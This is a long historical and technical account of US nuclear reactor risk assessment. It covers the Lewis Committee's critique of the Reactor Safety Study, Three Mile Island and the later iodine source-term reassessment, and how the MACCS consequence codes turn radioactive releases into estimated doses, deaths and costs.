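Some of the statistical faults mattered little. The team had fitted lognormal curves to data that did not look lognormal, and in places every data point lay on one side of the curve. The group thought this would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. The team had also "smoothed" its results by adding a tenth of the probability of each category of radioactive release to the neighbouring categories. The group called this plain wrong, but it had slightly raised the estimated risk. The group accepted expert opinion and data from other industries, provided that the analysts labelled them and carried their uncertainty through to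 the final answer, but the team had often failed to do either.

The Reactor Safety Study applied the results from two plants to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for doing so. Peach Bottom, the boiling water plant in the study, had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Many similar plants had no such device in 1975, and some still had none in 1978.

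### Operators and unlisted accidents

Nobody in the group was an expert on human error, and they were surprised that few of the study's reviewers had commented on it. The specialists they consulted thought the study's team had done well with poor data. Operators can make an accident much better or much worse, and both are difficult to put into an event tree. At Browns Ferry, operators had saved the reactor by improvising, but the study's main calculations did not count such improvisation. The group therefore suspected that the study had underrated operators' ability to control accidents, though it admitted having no numbers to support this. It also suspected that the team had missed some serious operator errors.

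The group asked whether the study had missed any accident that would at least double the risk. No one had found one since 1975. Several members argued from the operating record that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small number, but not by ten. The largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, and the study predicted one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, less than 100 times as long. If an unlisted type of accident were common enough to close much of that gap, its early stages should have begun to appear in minor incidents.

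This argument works only if somebody recognises the significance of the minor incidents. Von Hippel did not accept the conclusion because he doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex machine well enough to show that melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

### Objections to the health estimates

The Reactor Safety Study assumed that people with high doses would receive careful hospital treatment, in which case a dose of 510 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would kill half of them within 60 days. The experts the group consulted gave values between 400 and 600 rads, a range wide enough to double or halve the estimated number of early deaths. With minimal treatment, about three times as many people would die, and nobody had yet planned how to treat so many patients.

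For cancer, the study assumed that a given dose adds a fixed number of cases, whatever a person's existing risk. In the alternative model, the dose multiplies the existing risk, so the extra cases increase as people age. The group calculated that the alternative model would raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years and four if it lasted for life. Researchers could not yet tell from the evidence which model was right, because most of the survivors of the atomic bombs were still alive. The study set its upper limit for cancer deaths at three times its central estimate. The group thought a factor of five, and certainly no more than ten, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists.

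### Peer review and the executive summary

The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and the group complained that readers had to follow a calculation from one appendix to another without reaching the end of it. This was a serious fault, because other experts could trust the results only if they could check them. Few organisations had the resources to try, and much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry. The critics were also at fault, since many of their comments contained no analysis. The group thought part of the NRC's staff had responded to the attacks with a "siege mentality".

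The study team had sometimes dismissed good criticism. When reviewers worried about contaminated groundwater, the team replied that even a fairly small river, with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, would dilute the radioactive strontium to well below the legal limit. The group checked this with the study's own numbers. Such a river carries about 32 billion litres a day, and by the study's figures, more than 100 curies of strontium would enter it daily. That gives about 3 billionths of a curie per litre, ten times the limit for drinking water.

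The team had also defended fault trees with a chart of 50 predicted failure rates, all within a factor of four of the observed ones. The group pointed out that the predictions were for meters, switches and other simple devices whose failure rate depends on a single component, so their accuracy did not show whether a fault tree could predict the failure of a complicated system.

Several reviewers of the draft had asked the study team to label the deaths in the summary's charts as early fatalities, and to correct the marks showing where the curves for other disasters changed from past experience to extrapolation. The team made neither change. The Lewis Committee concluded that the executive summary described the study poorly, understated both the consequences and the uncertainty, and had lent itself to misuse. The committee would have preferred the NRC to publish the comparison with other risks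 separately.

The Union of Concerned Scientists went further and accused the team of dishonesty. Its August 1977 critique drew on internal memoranda by a team member, E. Gilbert, about quality assurance, the checks that a plant's builders had followed the design. Gilbert wrote that the team could either collect only evidence that the checks worked or examine the defects that government inspectors had found. He recommended examining the defects, and the team wrote a section on the subject but left it out of the final report.

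Lewis and most of his colleagues rejected the charge because Gilbert had recommended the honest course, but they condemned the team for even considering the alternative. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report. The team said the missing section was not relevant to the task, but Gilbert told the group that opponents of nuclear power could have misused the findings and that leaving them out was the right decision.

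### Too high or too low

The group's central finding was that it could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the team had greatly understated their error bounds. The stated factor of five was too small, though the group could not say by how much.

The Lewis Committee could not say whether the study's estimates of risk were too high or too low. The weak treatment of common-cause failures and the possibility that some accidents had been left out suggested that the estimates were too low, while the lack of credit for operators who improvised and the habit of choosing cautious values for uncertain quantities suggested that they were too high. Nobody could measure these effects well enough to work out the net error.

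The group wanted the NRC to move faster to expand its use of risk assessment, especially to decide which hazards deserved attention. It complained that neither the agency's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the study's findings on transients, small pipe breaks and human error.

EPRI, the utilities' research institute, disputed the Lewis Committee's finding about whether the study's results were too high or too low. In a report for EPRI, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, consultants at Science Applications, Inc. argued that the results were probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low. They agreed with Lewis on most other issues, and said the study's error bounds were too small by a factor of 13, a figure Lewis had not provided.

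The reply therefore strengthens half of the central finding. The other half depends mainly on the claim that the true risk could be no more than four times the estimate, which for core melts would mean at most one in 5,000 reactor-years. The operating record was still far too short to establish this limit, so it had to come from analysis, including judgements about common causes and unlisted accidents. Some of the Lewis group might have found the limit plausible, since they too thought unlisted accidents could raise the risk only by a small multiple. But Science Applications was offering another estimate of quantities that the group thought nobody could yet estimate well, and it was doing so on behalf of an industry with an interest in a low answer.

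### The January 1979 statement and Three Mile Island

The NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings in a policy statement of 18 January 1979. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It still allowed its staff to use the methods, with care, where the data were good enough. Many people nevertheless took the statement as a repudiation of the whole study, and it gave staff who already distrusted probabilities an official reason to avoid them, which was nearly the opposite of what Lewis had recommended.

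Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a transient began at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, letting coolant escape as it would through a small pipe break. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

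The accident thus combined the three contributors that the Lewis group had accused the NRC of neglecting. It also followed a minor incident of the kind that some of the group's members expected to serve as a warning. In September 1977, while the group was at work, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut off the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. The lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

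President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reported in October 1979. It criticised the industry and the NRC for concentrating on large pipe breaks when small ones were more likely and their outcome depended more on the operators. It also found that, based on the Reactor Safety Study's figures, such an accident should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that US plants had run by then. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 and urged the agency to rely much more on quantitative risk analysis when it reviewed reactor designs.

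Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of hazards more than its absolute numbers, since one accident is weak evidence about a rate. But the accident fits poorly with the claim that the study was probably 12 times too pessimistic. If that correction applied to core melts, they would happen once in 240,000 reactor-years, and the chance of one in the first 400 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 600.

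The study had not predicted the accident in detail, and the reactor was of a different make from the one at Surry. But anyone who had used the study to set priorities would have paid more attention to stuck valves and confused operators. This argument restored the standing of risk assessment within the NRC, which included risk studies of individual plants in its 1980 post-accident action plan.

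## Estimates of escaping radioactivity before and after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island also cast doubt on the Level 2 estimates of how much radioactivity would escape from a plant. About half the core melted, yet almost none of its radioactive iodine reached the outside air. Fear of iodine had shaped the rules for reactor sites and the design of much safety equipment, so the NRC needed to know whether its estimates were wrong or luck had limited the release.

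### From the fuel to the outside air

While a reactor runs, radioactive gases and other volatile elements seep out of the fuel pellets into the narrow gap beneath the metal cladding, and they escape when the cladding splits in an accident. Far more radioactive material is released as the fuel overheats and melts. If the melt breaks through the reactor vessel, it erodes the concrete floor below, and gases from the concrete bubble through the melt and carry off still more.

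Xenon and krypton are noble gases, which react with almost nothing, so they leak out wherever air can. Iodine and caesium boil out of hot fuel but can condense or dissolve later. Lanthanum and similar metals mostly stay in the molten fuel.

Vapours from the melting core condense on cooler pipes or on airborne particles as they escape. The particles clump together and sink inside the containment. In a boiling water reactor, the steam may also pass through a deep pool, which traps much of the radioactive material. These processes take time, so much of the material is still airborne if the containment bursts while the core is melting. If the containment holds for a day, most of the particles will have settled.

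For each group of elements, the calculation is roughly a product of three fractions:

released fraction = f₁ × f₂ × f₃

Here f₁ is the fraction of the radioactive material that leaves the fuel, f₂ is the fraction of the released material that gets through the reactor's pipes, and f₃ is the fraction of the material entering the containment that reaches the outside air.

Take iodine at a pressurised water reactor. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Estimate of Radionuclide Release Characteristics Into Containment Under Severe Accident Conditions* reproduces the Reactor Safety Study's figures: 1.7 percent leaves from the gap, 88.3 percent during melting and 10 percent during the attack on the concrete. That makes 100 percent. The study team assumed that none of it would stick in the pipes. If the sprays failed and pressure burst the containment, they expected 70 percent of the core's iodine to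 escape, which implies that f₃ was 0.7:

1.0 × 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.7

Now suppose that half the iodine sticks in the pipes, and that the containment holds long enough for 98 percent of the rest to settle or dissolve:

1.0 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

The release is 70 times smaller, although all the iodine still leaves the fuel. The second set of numbers is invented, but much of the argument after Three Mile Island was about f₂ and f₃. The formula also does not show that material that has settled on a surface keeps producing heat and can evaporate again hours later.

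### The 1962 assumption and the release categories

For licensing, the Atomic Energy Commission had used a much cruder estimate. In 1962 it published *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (TID-14844), for judging whether a reactor was far enough from its neighbours. Applicants had to assume that a core melt instantly released all of the core's noble gases, half its iodine and 1 percent of everything else into the containment. Later guides called for treating about 90 percent of the iodine as elemental, the volatile form.

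This licensing source term describes what enters the containment, so it corresponds to f₁ × f₂ and leaves out f₃. It was not derived from a particular sequence of failures. Nor was it conservative for every element, because the 1 percent included caesium, all of which leaves the fuel in the Reactor Safety Study's calculation. According to Brookhaven, engineers went on to use TID-14844 not only to choose sites but also to design sprays and filters, protect control rooms and test whether equipment would survive the radiation.

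The Reactor Safety Study team wanted the release to the open air. They sorted their accident sequences into nine categories for the pressurised water plant and five for the boiling water plant, and gave each a frequency, a start time, a duration, a height and a rate of heat release. Eleven of the 14 involve a core melt, and the NRC's *Releases from Containment* (1975), part of an appendix to the study, gives these figures for them:

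| Category | What happens | Frequency per reactor-year | Hours until release | Iodine released | Caesium released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWR 1 | Steam explosion breaks vessel and containment | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 70% | 40% |
| PWR 2 | Sprays and heat removal fail, pressure bursts containment | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 70% | 50% |
| PWR 3 | Containment bursts before the core melts | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 20% | 20% |
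| PWR 4 | Containment fails to seal, spray injection fails | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 9% | 4% |
| PWR 5 | Containment fails to seal, sprays work | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3% | 0.9% |
| PWR 6 | Core melts through the floor, sprays fail | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| PWR 7 | Core melts through the floor, sprays work | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| BWR 1 | Steam explosion in the vessel | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 40% | 40% |
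| BWR 2 | Containment bursts, then the core melts | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 90% | 50% |
| BWR 3 | Containment fails, pool or building traps some material | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| BWR 4 | Containment leaks into the reactor building | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 0.08% | 0.5% |

(PWR stands for pressurised water reactor and BWR for boiling water reactor.)

At the pressurised water plant, two melts in three fall into the mildest category. Only about one in five releases a tenth or more of the iodine, compared with more than nine in ten at the boiling water plant. The reassuring picture of a molten core sinking into the soil with little release therefore came from the pressurised water plant. The estimated frequency of melts at the boiling water plant was about half as high, which partly made up for its weaker containment.

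Sprays reduce the iodine release by a factor of three when the containment has failed to seal (categories 4 and 5) and by a factor of 40 when it stays closed until the core melts through the floor (categories 6 and 7).

### The missing iodine

On 14 August 1980, William Stratton of Los Alamos and A. P. Malinauskas and D. O. Campbell of Oak Ridge wrote to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to say that its estimates for iodine were badly wrong. All three scientists had helped with the technical analyses for President Carter's commission on the accident.

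The core at Three Mile Island had held comparable amounts of radioactive xenon and iodine. Between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of the xenon escaped, but only 13 to 18 curies of the iodine. Since the xenon had found a way out of the plant, an intact containment could not fully explain why so little iodine escaped. Something had held back the iodine 100,000 to a million times more effectively than the xenon.

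They reasoned that iodine leaves the fuel already combined with caesium, as the salt caesium iodide. Elemental iodine is volatile and can escape through a leak, but caesium iodide condenses on metal cooler than about 400 to 500°C. It also dissolves in water or wet steam and tends to stay dissolved.

Several findings suggested that iodine released from damaged fuel combines with caesium. Fuel contains about ten times as much caesium as iodine, which is plenty for the iodine to combine with, and the two elements leak out of damaged fuel rods together when a reactor's power changes. When experimenters made used fuel fail under simulated accident conditions, they recovered most of the iodine as caesium iodide. In seven earlier accidents and experiments that destroyed fuel in water, less iodine had escaped than the NRC's models would predict. But about 20,000 curies of iodine escaped in the reactor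 accident at Windscale in England, which took place in oxidising conditions without water.

The three admitted that data on many of these incidents were hard to find and that nobody had done the definitive experiments. They still called the assumption of elemental iodine an error and rejected the view that it was at least cautious. They warned that filters and sprays designed for one chemical form might not be the best for another.

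They thought the public risk from iodine might be lower by orders of magnitude if the core was wet and the containment stayed reasonably intact. Levi's *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants* puts the release at Three Mile Island at about one ten-millionth of the reactor's iodine. That is 200 times less than in WASH-1400's mildest melt category, but in that category the core melts through the floor, which did not happen at Three Mile Island. The accident also could not show how much iodine would escape from a burst containment, and those were the releases likely to kill people.

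### The reassessment

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first responded with a technical review, NUREG-0772, in 1981. NUREG-0772 agreed that most of the iodine would take the form of caesium iodide in most accidents. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the work worthwhile, but in March 1981 it told the NRC that the draft lacked the planned review of past accidents. It also advised the NRC to delay a companion report on what the findings meant for regulation until the data had been examined.

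Many of the calculations in NUREG-0772 were rough and applied only to the conditions they assumed. Battelle's Columbus laboratory then linked a set of computer codes to follow whole accidents. One code calculated how fast the water boiled away, when the core melted and when the vessel failed. Others used the temperatures to estimate how much of each element left the fuel and how much stuck inside the coolant system. Further codes modelled the molten core's attack on the concrete, the particles this produced and their removal in the containment. The laboratory published the results as BMI-2104, and an improved version of the codes became the Source Term Code Package.

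In 1983 the NRC asked the American Physical Society for an outside review of the science. The society's *Radionuclide release from severe accidents at nuclear power plants* starts from the low iodine release at Three Mile Island and examines how far the same would hold in other severe accidents. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, led the study group, which reported in February 1985.

The group found good reasons to expect smaller releases in many accidents. As Levi explained that May, scale-model tests and new calculations showed that a containment could withstand about 2.5 to 4 times its nominal design pressure. If it failed, it would probably do so after tens of hours, by leaking or cracking. The group thought it very unlikely that a steam explosion would be big enough to break the building, because that would require a sufficiently hot melt, a large area of contact between melt and water,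 and no blanket of vapour between them. The group also accepted the new chemistry of iodine and caesium, and noted that ice beds, water pools and neighbouring buildings could trap escaping material.

Even so, the group said it was "impossible to make the sweeping generalization" that releases would always be small. One reason was that the molten core could react with the concrete and drive out lanthanum and other elements that normally stay behind. Small amounts of these elements matter because, for someone five miles downwind, a release of 0.1 percent of the lanthanum gives the same whole-body dose as 4 percent of the iodine or all of the noble gases. The size of the release depends on the melt's temperature, which nobody could yet calculate well. Some early calculations gave larger releases than the Reactor Safety Study had.

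Another reason was that radioactivity might bypass the containment, through a door or valve left open or a burst pipe outside it. This has much the same effect as an early containment failure, because the material gets out before it has time to settle. The group had discounted early failure, but it was most confident about the large, dry containments of most pressurised water reactors. Some boiling water reactors had smaller containments, in which hydrogen explosions were a greater risk, though igniters or a nitrogen atmosphere protected them.

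A committee of the American Nuclear Society had reviewed much the same evidence in 1984 and concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's source terms were too high by a factor of more than ten, and in some cases by several factors of ten. An industry-funded programme called IDCOR also expected much lower releases, and saw no need for major changes at existing plants. Neither review was fully independent, since Stratton, who had signed the 1980 letter, chaired the Nuclear Society's committee, and the industry stood to gain from lower estimates. Steve Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, by contrast, wanted more attention to broken steam-generator tubes, which let coolant bypass the containment and had already caused trouble at working reactors.

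The estimates mattered financially and politically because utilities had to plan for emergencies within ten miles of a plant, and Robert Bernero, a senior NRC official, thought the new source terms might cut that to five or six. The physicists gave no opinion on the planning rules, which were outside their charter. But they had reason to be wary of the calculations, because results for the same event could vary widely between computer codes, and between users of the same code.

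The NRC published its own conclusions in July 1986 in *Reassessment of the technical bases for estimating source terms* (NUREG-0956). A reactor at Chernobyl exploded while the staff were finishing the report, and they noted that it differed too much from American reactors for its releases to apply directly to them. The Department of Energy had already complained to the NRC that the draft gave too little credit to progress made by others.

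The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *ACRS Comments on NUREG-0956* (1986) considers what the new methods had achieved. The committee wrote that, after years of research, NUREG-0956 said little about the results except that one could not generalise from them. An early aim had been to find a single source term for most reactors, and the report only hinted that this might be impossible. It described the uncertainties without quantifying them. Users of the methods also had to make many decisions about how the core melted, which significantly affected the results.

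The committee found it "remarkable" that nobody had seriously tried to model the Three Mile Island accident. The omission is hard to excuse, because the accident had prompted the reassessment and was the best available test of the codes on a full-sized reactor.

### MELCOR and the new licensing source term

Sandia developed MELCOR to replace the Source Term Code Package. MELCOR divides a plant into compartments, such as part of the core, a length of pipe or a room in the containment, and joins them by flow paths. At each short time step, the code balances the mass and energy in every compartment. It calculates how hot the fuel is and how much of each group of elements it has released, then tracks the vapours and particles as they move with the flow and some condense, settle or dissolve. The next step starts from the new temperatures and pressures.

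An analyst still has to make judgements that the equations do not settle, such as the pressure at which a containment fails. Brookhaven National Laboratory notes that Sandia designed MELCOR to make it easier to vary such assumptions and see how much the results change, which partly addresses the committee's complaint about users. For NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 reassessment of five plants, analysts ran a limited number of cases on the older package and asked experts to judge what the codes could not calculate. Later analysts used MELCOR to reconstruct the accidents at Fukushima.

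Calculations at Oak Ridge had meanwhile strengthened the chemical evidence. Beahm, Weber and colleagues (1992) modelled seven severe accidents to determine the form in which iodine enters the containment. In most of them it was almost entirely caesium iodide, and other forms never exceeded 3.2 percent. These results were calculated rather than measured, and they came from the laboratory where two of the 1980 letter's signatories had worked. The iodine also may not stay in the water, because radiation can turn dissolved iodide back into volatile iodine, especially once the water becomes acidic. A plant that relies on water to retain iodine therefore has to control the water's acidity.

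*Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1465; Soffer, Burson and colleagues, 1995) replaced TID-14844 with a new description of the release into the containment. It specifies the timing, elements, amounts and chemical form of the release, whereas TID-14844 assumed that everything arrived at once. Newer research on advanced reactors suggested slightly less iodine than TID-14844 had assumed but somewhat more caesium and tellurium, with the release starting an hour or more later.

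The NRC intended the new source term for future reactors but let the owners of existing ones propose using it. By February 2000 it had issued a rule allowing such an "alternative source term". Stratton read about the rule in a trade magazine and wrote to the NRC for copies of the documents, enclosing the 1980 letter that he believed had started the research.

For the next revision, Sandia examined high-burnup fuel, which has produced more energy per tonne before removal and so contains more fission products. Leonard, Gauntt and Powers (2007), in *Accident Source Terms for Boiling Water Reactors with High Burnup Cores*, prepared the technical basis for extending the 1995 source term to such cores and re-examined how it describes a release. The same three researchers and two NRC staff members then covered both high-burnup fuel and mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium as well as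 uranium, in *Accident Source Terms for Light-water Nuclear Power Plants Using High-Burnup or MOX* (Powers, Leonard and colleagues, 2011). They kept the pattern of the 1995 source term, which one of the NRC staff members, R. Y. Lee, had helped to write.

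## The computer codes that turn a release into deaths and costs

Analysts estimate the harm from a source term with a consequence code, a program that tracks the radioactive material downwind and calculates doses, deaths and costs. The Reactor Safety Study team used the first of the NRC's codes, CRAC (Calculation of Reactor Accident Consequences). Sandia later wrote its main successor, MACCS. *MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System (MACCS)* (Jow, Sprung and colleagues, 1990) sets out the calculation step by step.

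### Weather and the plume

The analyst first divides the release into segments and gives each one a start time, duration, height and heat content, and the fraction of each group of elements it carries. A hot plume may rise well above the plant and pass over the nearest people, but in a strong wind the turbulent air behind the building can hold it down.

Nobody knows what the weather will be on the day of an accident, so the code samples from a year of hourly records, which contains 8,760 possible starting times. It groups them by wind speed, how turbulent the air is, and how soon the plume would meet rain. It then draws more heavily from the rare groups that could cause early deaths, and gives each of those draws less weight to compensate. *Comparison of Average Transport and Dispersion* (Molenkamp, Bixler and colleagues, 2004) describes a test at a site in Oklahoma in which the code drew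 119 of the 2,370 hours in one common group of dry, windy hours, and 12 of the 31 hours in which the plume would meet light rain 6 to 11 kilometres away.

For each weather sequence, the code calculates the concentration in the air with the Gaussian plume equation, which takes its name from the bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread of the material around the centre of the plume:

χ(x, y, z) = Q / (2π u σy σz) × exp[−½ (y/σy)²] × exp[−½ ((z − h)/σz)²]

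- χ is the concentration at a point, added up over the time the plume takes to pass.
- x is the distance downwind, y the distance to one side of the plume's centreline, and z the height above the ground.
- Q is the amount of radioactivity released.
- u is the average wind speed.
- h is the height of the release.
- σy and σz are the standard deviations of the plume's sideways and vertical spread, which grow with x.
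- exp is the exponential function.

The plume cannot spread below the ground or above the layer of warm air that often caps the lower atmosphere. The code treats both as mirrors and adds the reflected material to the total.

Most of the physics is in the two σ values. At 10 kilometres, the formulas in the MACCS manual give σy = 604 metres and σz = 123 metres in moderately turbulent air, but only 296 and 51 metres in the very stable air of a calm night. At the same wind speed, a ground-level release therefore produces a centreline concentration about five times higher in the stable air. The experiments behind these formulas used ten-minute releases over flat prairie grass and measured out to one kilometre. The meteorologist Frank Pasquill extended the curves to 100 kilometres, and MACCS calculations commonly run to 500 miles (about 800 kilometres).

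Some of the material settles on the ground as the plume travels. In dry weather, the code multiplies the concentration at ground level by a deposition velocity, often about one centimetre per second, to calculate the deposition rate. At that velocity, a plume mixed evenly through the lowest kilometre of air loses only 3 to 4 percent of its particles in an hour. Rain removes them much faster. With the manual's sample values, an hour of rain removes 29 percent at 1 millimetre per hour and 71 percent at 5 millimetres per hour. Rain can therefore cause many early deaths if it falls as the plume passes over a city, or prevent them if it brings the material down on empty land beside the plant.

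The code repeats all this for about 150 weather sequences and 16 wind directions, each with its own downwind population, which gives about 2,400 results. In an example from the manual, 95 percent of the people within ten miles evacuate. If the release happens, there is a 20 percent chance of at least one early death, and the worst result is 30 deaths.

### Doses, evacuation and relocation

People receive radiation from the passing cloud, contaminated ground and material on their skin. They also breathe in particles from the cloud, breathe in dust that the wind stirs up later, eat contaminated food and drink contaminated water. The code calculates a dose for each of these seven pathways and reduces it for people in cars or buildings.

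It also reduces doses according to what the authorities do, which the analyst has to specify. In the first week, people near the plant evacuate after a delay, moving directly away from it at a set average speed. Others take shelter. Anyone outside those areas leaves only if the projected dose is too high, for example above 0.25 sieverts in seven days. (The sievert measures dose weighted for its biological effect. For most reactor accidents it is roughly 100 rads.)

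The delay before people leave can greatly change their risk of an early death. Suppose a person receives 0.5 sieverts from the cloud and then 0.1 sieverts an hour from the ground. If she leaves after 8 hours, her dose is 1.3 sieverts, which is too low to cause an early death in the model. If she stays for 24 hours, her dose is 2.9 sieverts, and she has about a 16 percent chance of an early death.

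### Early deaths

MACCS gives the risk *r* of an early death from damage to one organ as:

r = 1 − exp(−H), where H = ln 2 × (D/D₅₀)^β if D is above a threshold, and H = 0 otherwise

D is the dose to the organ, D₅₀ is the dose that would kill half the people who received it, and β sets how steeply the risk rises. The code adds up H for the bone marrow, the lungs and the gut. For bone marrow, the manual's sample values are a threshold of 1.5 sieverts, a D₅₀ of 3.8 sieverts and a β of 5. This D₅₀ is based on half the victims getting hospital care and half getting only first aid, which is more cautious than the Reactor Safety Study's assumption that everyone would get careful treatment.

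With these values, a dose of 1.9 sieverts carries a 2 percent risk of death and twice that dose carries a 50 percent risk, so a twofold error in the dose can change the risk more than twentyfold. The code divides the area around the plant more finely for early deaths than for cancers because averaging over a wide area would hide the places where the dose exceeds the threshold.

### Cancers and the linear no-threshold model

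For cancers at low doses, the standard assumption is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), under which risk is proportional to dose and no dose is free of risk:

r = k × D

Here k is the risk of a fatal cancer per sievert. If nᵢ people each receive a dose Dᵢ, the expected number of deaths is:

deaths = k × (n₁D₁ + n₂D₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the collective dose, in person-sieverts. Suppose 10,000 people near a plant receive 0.05 sieverts each and a million people further away receive 0.001 sieverts each. The collective dose is 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 person-sieverts. With k = 0.05, the model predicts 75 deaths. Fifty of these are among the million people further away, each of whom has an added risk of 1 in 20,000.

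If doses below 0.01 sieverts were harmless, the total would fall to 25. Jow and colleagues drew the dose-response curve as a dotted line below 0.1 sieverts because there were no data on cancer risk at such low doses. Such data would be very hard to get by counting cancers after an accident. At the rates in the Reactor Safety Study, a million people would have about 85,000 potentially fatal cancers in 50 years without any accident, and that number would typically vary by about 290 by chance, so fifty extra deaths could not be detected. The analyst has to choose a dose-response model on other grounds, and that choice became contentious in SOARCA.

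The value of k has also changed. The 1990 version of MACCS used a slightly curved formula, r = aD(b + cD), for doses in the first week and a straight line, r = abD, for the lower doses people receive later. The constants a, b and c differ between organs. If all organs receive the same dose, the sample values for the later period add up to about 0.019 fatal cancers per sievert. An update described by Jow and colleagues dropped the curve and raised the risk factors for most organs, and its values add up to about 0.05 at low doses. Before the update, the code would have calculated fewer than 30 deaths from the same collective dose of 1,500 person-sieverts.

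### Contaminated land and its cost

For the period after the emergency, the code compares the dose people would receive at home with a long-term limit set by the analyst. One example in the manual is 0.04 sieverts over five years, which gives a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal cancer at a risk of 0.05 fatal cancers per sievert. If the projected dose is above the limit, the code simulates cleaning the area and, if that isn't enough, also keeping people away while the radioactivity decays. If this would cost more than the property is worth, the code condemns the property. It handles farmland in a similar way and condemns fields that would be unusable for more than eight years.

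A larger release doesn't always cause proportionally more cancers, because more people have to leave, and some of the harm is counted as cost instead. A stricter dose limit also requires more people to leave, which reduces cancers and raises costs. The cost total covers evacuation, lodging, lost income, cleaning, lost crops and condemned property. It excludes reactor damage, replacement electricity, medical care, lawsuits and any value for shortened lives, so it is well below the full cost of an accident.

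### From CRAC to the current versions

CRAC2, released in 1982, improved on CRAC's weather sampling and its treatment of evacuation. Analysts used it for that year's siting study. Like CRAC, it applied the weather at the front of the plume to the whole plume, however long the release lasted.

MACCS could divide a release into several plume segments, which could travel in different directions if the wind at the plant changed between one segment and the next. It modelled long-term exposure in more detail and let users set almost every parameter. Chanin, one of its developers, dates its public release to 1987, and the NRC published the fully checked version in 1990. MACCS2 followed in 1998 with a more flexible model of emergency response, more radioactive isotopes and a better model of the food chain.

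Later work made the code easier to use and more detailed. *WinMACCS, a MACCS2 Interface for Calculating Health and Economic Consequences* (McFadden, Bixler and colleagues, 2007) documents a new interface, and Sandia National Laboratories' *MelMACCS User Guide* describes a program that transfers source terms from MELCOR to MACCS. For SOARCA, Sandia added more plume segments, finer wind directions and more groups of evacuees, and let evacuees follow the road network instead of all driving straight outwards. NRC's *MACCS Best Practices as Applied in the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* also lists a model of potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid, and new options for calculating cancers from low doses. *Implementation of Additional Models into the MACCS Code for Nearfield Consequence Analysis* (Clayton, 2021) describes new ways to model the plume close to the plant.

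### Testing the straight-line plume

In the basic model, the wind speed and rain can change from hour to hour, but each plume segment keeps moving in its original direction. Critics have long called this too simple. Defenders of the model reply that a risk study needs averages over many kinds of weather, and that the errors should largely cancel in those averages.

Molenkamp and colleagues tested that argument for the NRC. They simulated the same hypothetical release with MACCS2 and with a three-dimensional model from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. MACCS2 used records from one weather station, while the Livermore model used records from 100 surface stations and 15 sites that measured conditions higher in the atmosphere. They then compared average concentrations and deposits over a year in rings 10, 20, 50 and 100 miles from the source.

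The MACCS2 averages for whole rings were between 0.64 and 1.58 times the Livermore figures. The team also compared 192 averages for single wind directions. Nine were more than twice the Livermore value, all of them at 10 miles, and 12 were less than half of it, all at 50 or 100 miles. Only two differed by more than a factor of three.

This is good evidence that MACCS2 estimates collective dose, and therefore cancers, roughly correctly on open plains. It is weaker evidence for early deaths, which depend on the dose at a particular spot on a bad day. The team wanted a site with hills or a coast, but the only place they found in the country with enough upper-air measurements was flat. They also had to judge MACCS2 against another model because nobody had measured real releases over such distances.

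Other comparisons have been less favourable to the simple plume. West Germany's Karlsruhe nuclear research centre found that models in which the plume follows the changing wind gave more realistic results, and it replaced the straight-line plume in its own code. RAC, a consultancy working for the Department of Energy on a waste plant at Hanford, compared MACCS with such models. It judged the default deposition velocity too high, but found that other cautious assumptions more than made up for the error.

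Waters, Hanna and colleagues stress that MACCS2 is not meant to predict the consequences of an actual release. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of severe accident risks*, the overall uncertainty ranges in NUREG-1150, a major risk study, covered accident frequencies and source terms but not the consequence calculation.

### Who controls the codes

The NRC funds MACCS, and Sandia develops and maintains it. In 1990 the NRC released the code to its own staff and outside users, and the National Energy Software Center at Argonne distributed it on magnetic tape. Plant owners and consultants have since run it, and staff from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency helped write a report for the NRC on the code's use in regulation. Bixler and Nosek's *MACCS Theory Manual* describes the models in version 3.10, so outsiders can check individual steps without running the program.

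Before the second draft of NUREG-1150, Idaho National Engineering Laboratory checked the code line by line, and Ulf Tveten, a Norwegian specialist, compared its long-term exposure models with those of other countries. These reviews could reveal programming errors and weak models, but not whether later users would choose sensible inputs. The NRC warned in the 1990 manual that an inexperienced user could produce distorted results.

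### New York and the Indian Point inputs

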